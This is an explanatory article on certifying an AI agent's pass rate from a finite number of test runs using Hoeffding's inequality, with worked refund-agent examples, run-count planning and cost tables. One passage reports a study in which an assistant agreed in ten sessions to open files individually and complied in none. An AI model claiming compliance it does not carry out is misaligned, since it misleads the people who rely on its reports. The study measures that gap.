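# Certifying an AI agent's pass rate from a finite number of test runs with Hoeffding-style bounds

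## What a pass-rate specification claims and what test runs can show

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task step by step, calling tools such as a search engine, a database or a payment system. Given the same task twice, an agent may succeed once and fail once. A specification for an agent therefore often states a rate, such as "passes at least 85% of the time", and a tester must judge from a finite number of test runs whether the agent meets it. A certificate is a statement that the agent meets the specification, issued under a rule whose chance of error the tester bounds in advance. The classical tool for building such rules is an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. It limits how far the average of independent observations is likely to stray from its expected value. Tighter inequalities exist for data that consist only of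 passes and fails.

### Why the same agent passes and fails

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and it normally draws each one at random from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, which in theory makes runs identical. In practice, floating-point rounding and the way a server batches requests shift the computed probabilities slightly from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software repair tasks, and the share of tasks solved still varied between repetitions at temperature 0. In one pair of runs they traced, both on a change to the web framework Django, the model's reasoning was the same for the first 93 tokens and differed at token 94. One run then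 searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

An agent's tools and environment also add variation. A web search or an outside service may return different results for identical inputs (Roitman, 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*), and every later step depends on those results. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the sampling noise from three models that operate a desktop computer by setting the temperature to 0 and using a server set-up in which batching does not affect the result. Two of the models became more consistent and one became less so, and all three still failed to repeat some of their successes. Ambiguous instructions also caused variation, because an agent may choose one reasonable reading in one run and another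 in the next, when only one of them counts as success. Testers usually cannot control the randomness from outside, because commercial services seldom guarantee deterministic seeds, the starting numbers from which a program generates its random choices (*ReasonBENCH*, 2025).

This makes a single pass weak evidence. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, including refunds. One open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% on all 20 attempts. Claude Opus 5, which had the best average, passed 66.5% of its runs and solved 47.5% of the tasks every time. *AgentWorld* (2026) describes declaring an agent ready after one successful run as a common mistake. An agent that passes half of its runs will pass a one-run test half of the time, and at a 5% risk of error, one pass rules out only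 agents that succeed less than 5% of the time. Running a larger set of tasks once each gives better evidence, but the score is still noisy. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), the same agent scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three attempts at the same cases.

### Runs, evaluators and pass rates

A run is one complete execution of the agent on a task, scored pass or fail by an evaluator. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing agents, defines an evaluator as a function that takes the task's input and the agent's output and returns 1 if the output is acceptable and 0 if it is not. The evaluator may be a fixed rule or another language model acting as a judge. For refunds, Li and colleagues use executable checks on the company's records after the run. The agent passes only if it put the right order into the right state and did not touch an unrelated customer or item.

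The true pass rate, p, is the probability that a run passes. Nobody observes it. The observed pass rate, p̂, is the number of passes divided by the number of runs, n:

p̂ = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n, where rᵢ is 1 if run i passes and 0 if it fails.

A pass-rate specification is the claim that the agent's true pass rate, p, is at least the required threshold, θ. The only evidence available for this claim is p̂, the pass rate observed in the test runs.

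Suppose a company wants an agent to handle refund requests and sets θ = 0.85. A tester randomly draws 200 requests of the kind the company receives and runs the agent once on each. The agent passes 180 runs, so p̂ = 0.90.

To infer p from p̂, the tester needs a model of how the runs are generated. The usual model treats them as tosses of a biased coin, where every run passes with the same probability p and no run affects another. This requires the agent's prompt, tools, language model and control program to stay fixed during the test, so the model no longer holds if a provider updates the language model halfway through. Requests can still differ in difficulty. Some may succeed every time and others never, as with many of the tasks in the experiment of Li and colleagues. If the tester draws each request afresh, p is the average probability of passing over all requests. A specification of 85%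 therefore doesn't limit which requests make up the other 15%, and a company that cares about a particular kind of refund has to write a separate specification for it.

The observed pass rate p̂ is easily mistaken for the true pass rate p. For an agent with 8 passes in 10 trials, *AgentWorld* gives the chance that eight users in a row are all well served as 2.2%. That number is the chance that eight trials drawn without replacement from those ten are all passes. An agent whose true pass rate is 0.80 serves eight independent users in a row well with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17%, and ten trials are far too few to establish that the true rate is 0.80.

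The refund agent's observed pass rate of 0.90 leaves a similar gap. Under the coin-tossing model, a borderline agent, with a true pass rate of exactly 0.85, passes 170 of 200 runs on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.85 × 0.15), or about 5. It passes 180 or more in about 2.5% of tests, so it could have produced this result, though not often. Nine passes in 10 runs would give the same observed rate but much weaker evidence, because a borderline agent does at least that well in 54% of tests, and an agent with a true pass rate of 0.70 does so in 15%.

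### Two ways to be wrong

In practice, testers often ignore this. Roitman describes a "pass-rate oracle" in which the tester runs the agent 10 to 50 times and checks that the observed pass rate reaches a threshold. He advises setting the threshold somewhat below the agent's expected rate to allow for chance, but gives no error bound. If the tester requires at least 17 passes in 20 runs (85%), an agent whose true pass rate is 80% will meet the threshold 41% of the time. An agent that fails one run in fifty on average will still pass 50 out of 50 more than a third of the time, so even a perfect score does not prove that an agent never fails.

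A tester can certify an agent whose true pass rate is below θ, or fail to certify an agent that meets the specification. The certification error, α, is the highest probability of certifying a below-threshold agent that the tester will allow. The miss probability, β, is the probability of failing to certify an agent that meets the specification. For a fixed number of runs, lowering one raises the other, as the refund test shows when the number of passes required for a certificate changes:

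| Passes required out of 200 | Chance of certifying an agent with p = 0.85 | Chance of missing an agent with p = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | 55% | 1% |
| 175 | 19% | 10% |
| 180 | 2.5% | 44% |

The middle column gives the upper bound on the certification error, because an agent with a pass rate below 0.85 reaches the required count less often than one at exactly 0.85.

A certificate must bound α because the people who rely on it, who may never see the test data, need to know how often the procedure certifies a bad agent. A high β is bad for the developer, whose good agent may go uncertified, but it does not make any issued certificate less trustworthy. β still matters when planning the size of a test, because a procedure that never certifies anything has α = 0 but is useless, with β = 1.

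The meanings of α and β vary between papers, and sometimes within one. Bhardwaj first defines α as the chance of failing an agent that meets the threshold and β as the chance of passing one that does not, but his soundness theorem uses α as the bound on passing an agent below the threshold. This does little harm to his basic verdict rule, which uses a two-sided interval that guards against both mistakes. It matters more for the sequential test in the same paper, which follows the first definition. In his example, with θ = 0.90, α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, an agent whose true pass rate has dropped to 0.80 may pass with probability up to 10%, twice what a reader would expect from the theorem's definition of α. From here on, α means the risk of certifying an agent below the threshold.

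### Why there is a third verdict

An agent without a certificate may still be good. In the bottom row of the table, a good agent goes uncertified in 44% of tests, and reporting those results as failures would lead developers to try to fix an agent that works. Bhardwaj therefore uses three verdicts, based on a confidence interval, which is a range of pass rates compatible with the results. The verdict is PASS if the whole interval lies at or above θ, FAIL if it all lies below θ, and INCONCLUSIVE otherwise.

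His worked example uses the refund agent's numbers, with θ = 0.85, a nominal 95% interval and an observed rate of 0.90 throughout. The lower limit is about 0.79 for 45 passes in 50 runs and about 0.83 for 90 in 100, so both tests are inconclusive. For 180 in 200 it is just above 0.85, so the verdict is PASS. He uses the Wilson interval, an approximate method for pass/fail data. Because the margin is thin, a more cautious method can return INCONCLUSIVE on the same 200 runs.

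Inconclusive results are common when the difference to be detected is small. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) used Hoeffding's inequality to certify which of several actions best helps an agent recover from a failure, on simulated data with known success rates. With a difference of 0.40, the share of correct certificates rose from 40.5% at 64 runs per action to 97.9% at 128. With a difference of 0.06, it stayed below 0.1% even at 512 runs. The method was very conservative and issued no false certificates in any condition. More runs do not help when an agent's true pass rate p exactly equals the threshold θ. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the requirement p ≥ θ then holds, but with no margin by which a finite sample could separate p from θ.

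### What "95% confidence" means

A certificate with α = 0.05 carries 95% confidence, which describes the procedure over repeated use. If a tester applied the same rule repeatedly to a below-threshold agent, with fresh runs each time, at most 5% of the tests would end in a certificate. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* states that the probability is over the randomness of the sampled runs. The agent's true pass rate is fixed, and only the sample of runs is random.

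With α = 0.05, an agent that falls short of the specification has at most a 5% chance of being certified. This does not mean that a certified agent has a 95% probability of being good. If a company tests 1,000 agents, of which 900 fall short of the specification and 100 meet it, and its rule certifies half of the good ones, up to 45 bad agents receive certificates alongside 50 good ones. Nearly half of the certificates could then be false. The wording of theorems can encourage the mistake. Bhardwaj states in a soundness theorem that if the verdict is PASS, the true pass rate is at least θ, less a small tolerance, with probability at least 1 − α. Read as a claim about agents that have already passed, this does not follow from the properties of the interval.

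A tester who wants a probability for this agent needs a prior, which is an assumption about how likely the various pass rates were before the test. Bhardwaj offers this kind of Bayesian analysis for detecting whether an agent has got worse. For the refund agent, a prior that treats every pass rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely gives a probability of about 97.6% that p is at least 0.85. A company that knows most of its earlier agents fell short would start with a prior that favors lower pass rates and get a lower probability.

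The 5% also applies to a single certificate. A company that issues many, or that keeps adding runs after an inconclusive result and checks again, has more chances to be wrong. The union bound limits the combined risk, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. With ten certificates at α = 0.005 each, the probability that the tester certifies at least one below-threshold agent is at most 0.05, whether or not the tests share data. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) divides its error allowance among many hypotheses about an agent in the same way.

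## How Hoeffding's inequality turns a count of passes into a certificate

To bound the certification error, a tester has to know how often luck lifts the observed pass rate above the true one by a given amount. For the refund agent the amount that matters is 0.05, the distance between the observed 0.90 and the threshold of 0.85. Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit for any excess ε greater than zero:

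P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

The left side is the probability that the observed pass rate of n independent runs exceeds the true pass rate p by ε or more. The right side depends only on n and ε, so the tester can calculate it without knowing p. Here exp(x) means e raised to the power x. With ε = 0.05, the right side equals exp(−1), or about 37%, for 200 runs and exp(−5), or about 0.7%, for 1,000 runs.

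### Why the inequality holds

The proof starts from a much weaker fact, Markov's inequality. If a quantity U is never negative, the probability that it reaches a level t is at most its expected value divided by t: P(U ≥ t) ≤ E[U]/t. In a town with an average income of 30,000, at most a tenth of the residents can earn 300,000 or more, because that tenth alone would earn all of the town's income. Markov's inequality is almost useless on a raw count of passes. If a borderline refund agent passes 170 of 200 runs on average, the inequality only limits its chance of passing 180 or more to 170/180, or about 94%.

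The remedy is to apply it to an exponential of the count, as Scott and Zimmer (2014), in *Hoeffding’s Inequality*, explain in a set of lecture notes. Let D be the sum of the differences rᵢ − p over all n runs, where rᵢ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Then D = n(p̂ − p), and the observed rate exceeds the true one by ε or more exactly when D ≥ nε. For any positive number s, that happens exactly when exp(sD) ≥ exp(snε). Since exp(sD) is never negative, Markov's inequality gives

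P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−snε) × E[exp(sD)].

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. If the runs are independent, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values:

E[exp(sD)] = E[exp(s(r₁ − p))] × … × E[exp(s(rₙ − p))].

The proof uses independence only here. Hoeffding's lemma then bounds each factor: if a random quantity V has expected value 0 and always lies in an interval of width w, then E[exp(sV)] ≤ exp(s²w²/8). The difference rᵢ − p is either −p or 1 − p, so w = 1, each factor is at most exp(s²/8), and the product of all n is at most exp(ns²/8).

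The proof of the lemma uses the fact that the exponential curve bends upward, so over an interval of width w it lies below the straight line joining its endpoints. Replacing the curve with that line gives an upper bound on E[exp(sV)] that depends only on s and the two ends of the interval. The logarithm of that bound has value 0 and slope 0 at s = 0, and its second derivative is always w² × q(1 − q) for some q between 0 and 1. Since q(1 − q) is never more than 1/4, the logarithm is at most s²w²/8 by Taylor's theorem. This 1/4 is the variance of one run of an agent that passes half the time, so Hoeffding's inequality allows for that much chance variation whatever agent is under test. A single run at a pass rate of 0.85 has a variance of only 0.1275, which is why tighter limits exist for pass/fail data.

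Putting the pieces together gives

P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−snε + ns²/8)

for every positive s, and so for the s that makes the right side smallest. The exponent is a parabola in s with its lowest point at s = 4ε, where it equals −4nε² + 2nε² = −2nε². For 200 runs and ε = 0.05, choosing s = 0.1 would give a bound of 47% and s = 0.4 a worthless 100%. The best choice, s = 0.2, gives the 37% above.

Scott and Zimmer also derive Chebyshev's inequality by applying Markov's inequality to a square instead of an exponential. Assuming the largest possible variance, it limits the chance that p̂ differs from p by 0.05 or more to 10% for 1,000 runs and 5% for 2,000. The corresponding Hoeffding limits are 1.3% and 0.009%. At 200 runs Chebyshev's limit is lower (50% against 74%), but Hoeffding's falls exponentially with the number of runs, while Chebyshev's only halves when that number doubles.

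### From the inequality to a certificate

To build a certificate, the tester works backwards. The allowed certification error α comes first, and the tester looks for the slack ε at which the bound equals it. Solving exp(−2nε²) = α gives ε = √(ln(1/α)/(2n)), where ln is the natural logarithm. Subtracting this slack from the observed pass rate gives a lower limit:

L = p̂ − √(ln(1/α)/(2n))

The rule is to certify the agent if L ≥ θ.

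If the agent's true pass rate p is below the threshold θ, the rule certifies it with probability at most α. The tester certifies the agent only if p̂ − ε ≥ θ. Since θ > p, this means that p̂ − p > ε. By Hoeffding's inequality, that happens with probability at most exp(−2nε²), which equals α by the choice of ε.

The argument covers every agent below the threshold, and for agents well below it the risk is much smaller than α. An agent with a true pass rate of 0.80 earns a certificate at θ = 0.85 only if its observed pass rate exceeds 0.80 by at least the slack plus 0.05. With 200 runs and α = 0.05, the chance of that is at most 0.06%. The tester must fix n and α before the test, because the slack depends on both. Adding runs until L crosses θ requires a different bound.

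For the refund agent at α = 0.05, ln(1/α) is about 3.00. With 200 runs the slack is 0.087, so 180 passes (a pass rate of 0.90) give L ≈ 0.813, which is below 0.85, and the result is inconclusive. With 1,000 runs the slack shrinks to 0.039, so 900 passes (the same pass rate) give L ≈ 0.861, and the tester certifies the agent.

Hoeffding's rule gives an inconclusive verdict on the 200 runs, while Bhardwaj's Wilson interval gives a PASS on the same data. Hoeffding's rule would have required 188 passes. A borderline agent gets that many in about one test in 15,000, so the rule's actual risk is far below the 5% it was designed for. Because of this extra caution, the developer of a good agent needs more runs to certify it.

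### One-sided and two-sided limits

The same proof applied to failures instead of passes shows that p̂ falls short of p by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2nε²). By the union bound, the chance of an error of that size in either direction is at most the sum of the two:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting this equal to α gives a slack of √(ln(2/α)/(2n)), and the interval from p̂ minus the slack to p̂ plus the slack contains the true pass rate with probability at least 1 − α. The 2 inside the logarithm costs little. It matters mainly in close cases, such as 890 passes in 1,000 runs with θ = 0.85:

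| Passes | One-sided lower limit (α = 0.05) | Two-sided interval (α = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 180 of 200 | 0.813 | 0.804 to 0.996 |
| 890 of 1,000 | 0.851 | 0.847 to 0.933 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 0.861 | 0.857 to 0.943 |

The one-sided limit is right for a tester who only wants to show that p is at least θ. Underestimating a good agent cannot produce a false certificate, so there is no reason to reserve part of α for that error. The two-sided interval is right for a tester who reports a range for p and wants both ends to hold simultaneously.

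A FAIL verdict does not by itself require the two-sided version. For any one agent, only one of the two verdicts can be false, depending on whether the agent's true rate is below θ, so using ln(1/α) at both ends still keeps the chance of a false verdict at or below α.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies certificates that bound the probability that an agent completes a multi-step task within a budget of attempts. For a dangerous capability, the upper bound matters because the useful claim is that this probability is low.

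Comparing options requires both lower and upper limits, since the tester must show that one option's lower limit is above the others' upper limits. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu and colleagues certify a recovery action as best only if its observed success rate, less any cost penalty, exceeds every other action's by more than twice the slack, with the error allowance split across all the actions. With three actions, 512 runs each and α = 0.05, twice the slack is about 0.14. A true difference of 0.06 is far below that, which fits the fact that they obtained almost no certificates at that difference in their simulations.

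### What the bound does not need

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any number of runs. With ten runs the slack at α = 0.05 is 0.39, so a perfect score certifies only a pass rate of 0.61, but that certificate is as valid as one from a thousand runs. The textbook interval, which treats p̂ as if it followed a normal distribution, has no such guarantee. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, tested it on a system that gives a reward in one run out of a thousand. With 500 runs per test, a nominal 95% interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time. In most tests no run gave a reward, so the sample had no variation and the interval shrank to a single point. Similarly, an agent that fails once in a thousand runs would usually pass all 500, and the textbook interval would then contain only a pass rate of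 1.

Such failures also occur in less contrived systems. Budde and colleagues took 44 cases from a standard collection of models and repeated a 1,000-run test 5,000 times on each. The normal interval's coverage was significantly below 95% in 10 cases. The Hoeffding interval contained the reference value every time, which confirms that it is safe but suggests it is much wider than it needs to be.

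The tester does not need to know the variance either. Some inequalities use the variance to give tighter limits, but for pass/fail runs it equals p(1 − p), and p is unknown. Budde and colleagues note that one of these, Bennett's inequality, is strictly worse than Hoeffding's with the largest possible variance inserted.

Scores can also be graded, because the lemma uses only the width of the interval in which a score must lie. An evaluator could, for example, give a refund run 0.5 for paying the right amount but sending the customer the wrong message. The certificate then applies to the agent's average score. For graded scores, Budde and colleagues prefer the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the whole distribution of scores rather than just their average. The interval it gives for the average always lies within Hoeffding's and can be half as wide. The scores do need known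 limits. If a quantity has an unknown distribution and no upper bound, such as the cost of a run that might go on indefinitely, no method can guarantee an interval for its average, because a very rare and very large value could dominate the average without appearing in the test.

The runs need not share one pass rate. The course notes *Concentration inequalities* include a version in which each observation has its own expected value. The proof is the same, with rᵢ − pᵢ in place of rᵢ − p, and the bound then applies to the average of the pᵢ. For example, if a tester uses a fixed list of 200 refund requests, and the agent passes half of them with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.75, the certificate applies to the average for that list, 0.85. It extends to the requests customers will send next month only if the list is a random sample of them. The runs must still be independent,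 and runs that influence each other need a different version of the inequality.

### From Hoeffding's paper to AI agents

The bound for passes and failures is older than Hoeffding's paper. According to the lecture notes *Concentration of measure*, Herman Chernoff derived the corresponding inequality for identical coin tosses and credited it to Herman Rubin. Okamoto proved the form exp(−2nε²) for such tosses in 1959, and some software still uses the name "Okamoto bound". In 1963, Hoeffding extended it to any independent quantities with known limits. Bentkus (2004) writes in *On Hoeffding's inequalities* that nobody improved on Hoeffding's inequalities until 1995, when Talagrand added missing factors to two of them.

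Computer scientists took up this kind of reasoning for model checking, in which a program tests whether a system meets a formal specification by exploring the states the system can reach. The number of states soon becomes too large to explore. In *Probabilistic verification of discrete event systems using acceptance sampling*, Younes and Simmons (2002) proposed simulating the system instead and applying a statistical test whose error probabilities the user sets in advance. This approach is called statistical model checking. In *Statistical Model Checking*, Legay and Delahaye (2010) explain that each simulation passes or fails, and the question is whether the pass probability p is at least a threshold θ. The method requires only the ability to run the system. Hoeffding's bound suits it because the bound contains no term for the system's size, so the number of runs needed does not grow with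 the number of states an agent can reach.

Younes and Simmons used hypothesis tests. Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues (2004), in *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking*, estimated the probability itself, with a guarantee from Hoeffding's bound. The model checker PRISM includes their method. In the survey by Budde and colleagues, three of the eight tools that estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs used the bound by default. Budde and colleagues advise against using it for pass/fail data because it needs too many runs.

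Legay and Delahaye warn that the method works only if chance governs everything in the system. If some choices are left open, such as what an opponent will do, there is no single p to estimate. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) handles open choices by estimating the probabilities of individual transitions and computing the best strategies from them. Its algorithm often takes minutes on systems for which earlier methods with guarantees would have run for longer than the age of the universe, but it needs a known lower limit on the transition probabilities. Someone who tests a finished agent can usually avoid the problem by keeping the agent unchanged and drawing the requests at random.

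Sampling is appealing for agents built on language models because the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no study that applied exhaustive model checking to realistic long tasks, where a plan may involve hundreds of actions. But sampling such agents is slow. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) reports statistical model checking of a social simulation in which a language model controlled one of the participants. Twenty simulations took 8,917 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds for the version without the language model. The experimenters used an interval based on the t-test, which is narrow when results vary little but relies on a normal approximation. A Hoeffding interval of the width they wanted would have required 738 simulations, or nearly four days at the same speed.

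*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, from October 2026, applies Hoeffding's bound directly. Adalat and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train several agents in a shared game, each with an objective that unfolds over time, such as breaching a guarded area at some point without ever colliding. A small automaton tracks each episode and returns 1 at the end if the agent met its objective and 0 otherwise. Their Theorem 4 gives the two-sided Hoeffding interval, with slack √(ln(2/α)/(2n)), clipped to [0, 1]. A corollary certifies the requirement p ≥ θ only when the lower end of the interval is at least θ. The training theory cannot replace this check, because the agents may settle into a stable set of strategies that leaves one of them below its threshold.

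Adalat and colleagues use one set of episodes to select the best learning method and agent for each game, and fresh episodes to compute the interval, so that lucky results during selection don't inflate it. With 1,000 fresh episodes for each of five training runs, the lower end of the interval is above the threshold in seven of the eight games they report. The exception is an apple-harvesting game with a threshold of 0.80, where the observed rate is 0.817 and the interval runs from 0.774 to 0.860. The published limits are averages over the five trained sets of agents, so certifying any one set would require the limits from its own 1,000 episodes.

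## How many runs a certificate needs

The refund agent's 200 runs left a slack of 0.087, too large to certify a threshold of 0.85 from an observed pass rate of 0.90. A tester who wants a smaller slack can start from the slack and solve for the number of runs. Setting exp(−2nε²) ≤ α and rearranging gives

n ≥ ln(1/α) / (2ε²)

| Slack (ε) | Runs at α = 0.05 | Runs at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 150 | 231 |
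| 0.05 | 600 | 922 |
| 0.02 | 3,745 | 5,757 |
| 0.01 | 14,979 | 23,026 |

Increasing confidence takes far fewer additional runs than increasing precision. Moving from 95% to 99% confidence adds about 54% to the number of runs in every row, because that number is proportional to the logarithm of 1/α. Cutting the slack from 0.10 to 0.01 multiplies the number by 100, because it is also proportional to 1/ε². At a slack of 0.05, a tester could lower the certification error to one in a million with 2,764 runs, which is fewer than a slack of 0.02 requires at 95% confidence.

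The formula also sets a minimum number of runs. An observed pass rate can't exceed 1, so the lower limit L can't exceed 1 − ε, and L can reach θ only if ε is at most 1 − θ. For θ = 0.85 and α = 0.05, this requires at least 67 runs, all of them passes. The 10 to 50 runs that Roitman suggests for a pass-rate check are therefore too few for a Hoeffding certificate at this threshold. For θ = 0.99, the minimum is 14,979 runs without a failure, although bounds designed for pass/fail data require far fewer.

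### Planning for a good agent to succeed

Suppose the refund agent's true pass rate is 0.90, a margin of 0.05 over the threshold, and the company pays for 600 runs to get a slack of 0.05. The tester will certify the agent only if its observed pass rate is at least 0.90, or 540 passes. The agent averages 540 passes, so it is certified in only about 53% of tests. In general, when the slack equals the margin, a good agent is certified only about half the time. The original test required 188 passes in 200 runs, which this agent would achieve only about 3% of the time.

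The margin has to leave room for bad luck as well as for the slack. The tester misses a good agent when p̂ < θ + ε. Since p = θ + Δ, this means that the observed rate falls short of the true one by more than Δ − ε. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of that to exp(−2n(Δ − ε)²), as long as Δ is larger than ε. For this to be at most β, the distance Δ − ε must be at least √(ln(1/β)/(2n)). The slack ε is itself √(ln(1/α)/(2n)), so the margin must be at least the sum of the two square roots. Solving for n gives the planning formula:

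n ≥ (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))² / (2Δ²)

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, this formula gives 528 runs for a margin of 0.10, 2,111 for 0.05 and 13,189 for 0.02. That is about three and a half times as many as the first formula gives for a slack of the same size.

The plan is more cautious than necessary because it uses Hoeffding's inequality twice. With 2,111 runs, the tester requires 1,851 passes, and an agent with a true pass rate of 0.90 gets 1,900 on average. The agent's chance of falling short is below 0.1%, although the plan allowed 10%. Only α needs a guarantee that holds whatever the true pass rate is, so a planner may assume a true rate of 0.90 and calculate this chance directly from the coin-tossing model. On that assumption, 1,100 runs are enough, because the same Hoeffding rule then requires 976 passes and the agent falls short in about 7% of tests.

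The margin is the hardest input to supply because nobody knows p in advance. The 200 runs can serve as a pilot for choosing n, but their standard error is about 0.02, so margins of 0.03 and 0.07 are both plausible. The planning formula gives 5,862 runs for the first and 1,077 for the second. The tester should leave the pilot runs out of the final count, because the bound assumes that n was fixed before any of the counted runs.

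Bhardwaj plans with a normal approximation instead:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2p̂(1 − p̂) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest drop in pass rate that the tester wants to detect, and z₁ and z₂ are points on the normal curve set by the two error rates (1.96 for a two-sided 5% and 1.28 for 10%). For a drop of 0.10, he puts the requirement at about 100 runs. That matches his formula at a pass rate of 0.95, but at 0.90 the formula gives 190, and a worked example in the same paper gives 109. Even 190 is far below Hoeffding's 528. The formula uses the smaller variance at high pass rates, but unlike Hoeffding's bound, it isn't guaranteed to hold for small samples. The factor of 2 is right for comparing two versions of an agent, each with its own runs, but a test of one agent against a fixed threshold doesn't need it.

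### An experiment on choosing the best action

In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu and colleagues save a failed agent's state and run several recovery actions from it, such as retrying the step, verifying the result or replacing the agent. Their main experiments with real models used eight runs per action. With three actions and α = 0.05, their certificate then requires a lead of 1.09 (twice the slack). Success rates cannot differ by more than 1, so no result could have earned a certificate. A pilot with 32 runs per action at 12 saved states also left every comparison unresolved after correction for multiple comparisons.

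Their simulations show how many runs the rule needs. For each number of runs they simulated 10,000 batches of 36 comparisons, or 360,000 in all:

| Runs per action | Lead required | Certified when the true lead is 0.40 | Certified when the true lead is 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.55 | 1.7% | none |
| 64 | 0.39 | 40.5% | 1 of 360,000 |
| 128 | 0.27 | 97.9% | none |
| 256 | 0.19 | 100% | 7 of 360,000 |
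| 512 | 0.14 | 100% | 136 of 360,000 |

At 64 runs, the required lead nearly equals the true lead of 0.40. The rule succeeds slightly less than half the time because the best action has to beat two others at once.

The simulation produced no false certificates, which is good evidence that the rule is cautious when its assumptions hold. But it drew every outcome independently, so it couldn't test whether real agent runs are independent.

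For three actions, the paper's planning condition requires n, the number of runs per action, to exceed 8 ln(6/α) divided by the square of the true lead. This means 240 runs per action for a lead of 0.40 and 10,639 for a lead of 0.06. Xu and colleagues put typical differences in recovery experiments at 5 to 10 percentage points and estimate that certifying a winner would take "hundreds or thousands" of runs per action. Their planning condition requires 3,830 runs per action for a 10-point difference and 15,320 for a 5-point difference. Hundreds of runs would be realistic only for someone willing to accept roughly even odds of getting a certificate.

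### When the bound is above 1

A Hoeffding bound can be uninformative when there are too few runs for the required precision. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, studied whether AI assistants follow a procedure they have agreed to follow, such as opening each of 50 files individually. The compliance gap is the share of sessions in which the assistant agrees to the procedure minus the share in which its tool-call log confirms that it complied. When the instruction was given no special emphasis, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten sessions and complied in none.

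Shin gives 4 exp(−nε²/2) as an upper bound on the chance that the measured gap is off by more than ε in either direction. For the 240 sessions of the first experiment and ε = 0.05, the bound is 2.96, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. For all 2,031 sessions in the paper, it is still about 0.32. Shin calls the 240-session bound loose and relies on bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the observed sessions.

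The factor of 4 arises because the proof bounds the two rates separately, allows each half of the total error, and counts deviations in both directions. It is simpler to score each session by its own difference, which is 1, 0 or −1. These scores span an interval of width 2, so Hoeffding's inequality gives 2 exp(−nε²/2), half of Shin's bound. At 240 sessions this is 1.48, which still guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering it to 0.05 would take 2,952 sessions, compared with 3,506 for Shin's bound.

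The problem is the choice of ε. With the better bound, 240 sessions would give a precision of 0.18 at 95% confidence, enough to establish a gap as large as the one Shin reports for Claude Sonnet 4. Pooling all 2,031 sessions is also less useful than it looks, because they come from experiments with different instructions, tools and models, and the bound would apply only to the average over that mixture.

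### What a certificate costs

Bhardwaj's figures for the cost of one run range from less than a tenth of a cent to $15. At the low end are his own measurements, with averages of up to $0.0033 per run. Those runs were very short, at roughly 100 to 560 tokens each, and resemble single answers more than long tasks. For a customer support agent built on GPT-4o he assumes $0.15, and for complex runs on the most capable models $5 to $15. Multiplying by the number of runs in the Hoeffding plan, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, gives the price of one certificate:

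| Cost per run | Margin 0.10 (528 runs) | Margin 0.05 (2,111 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| $0.0033 | $2 | $7 |
| $0.15 | $79 | $317 |
| $5 | $2,640 | $10,555 |
| $15 | $7,920 | $31,665 |

The prices *TraceBench* (2026) listed in August 2026 help show which row applies. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens, $0.50 per million cached input tokens, and $25 per million output tokens. A refund run that reads 100,000 tokens, 80,000 of them from the cache, and writes 5,000 would cost about $0.27 with that model and less than two cents with the much cheaper MiniMax M2.7. A certificate at a margin of 0.05 would then cost about $560 with Opus or $35 with MiniMax. To reach $5 at the Opus prices, a run would have to write something like 100,000 tokens and reread five million from the cache. Bhardwaj's $0.15 is therefore about right for a customer service task, and his $5 to $15 fits only long tasks.

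In *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark of agents that have to reason about what others know, a single run cost between $0.002 and $0.256 depending on the model. *InferenceBench* (2026) gives agents two hours to speed up the software that serves a language model, and 12 runs cost about $70 to $1,650, or $6 to $138 each. A certificate based on 2,111 such runs would cost about $12,000 to $290,000. Tasks in *EnactToM* took 16 minutes on average, so 2,111 runs would take more than three weeks if run one at a time.

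These costs help explain why benchmark developers often test each model only once. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, costs several hundred dollars, and one pass through SWE-bench Multimodal costs more than $2,200 for the most expensive model examined. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) ran each model once on its computer-use tasks, following the earlier benchmark OSWorld. It suggests that OSWorld used single runs because a pass could cost thousands of dollars and because more than 300 independent tasks should average out most of the variation. Three hundred runs give a Hoeffding slack of 0.071 at α = 0.05, which is adequate for a rough score but too large to certify an agent with a margin of 0.05.

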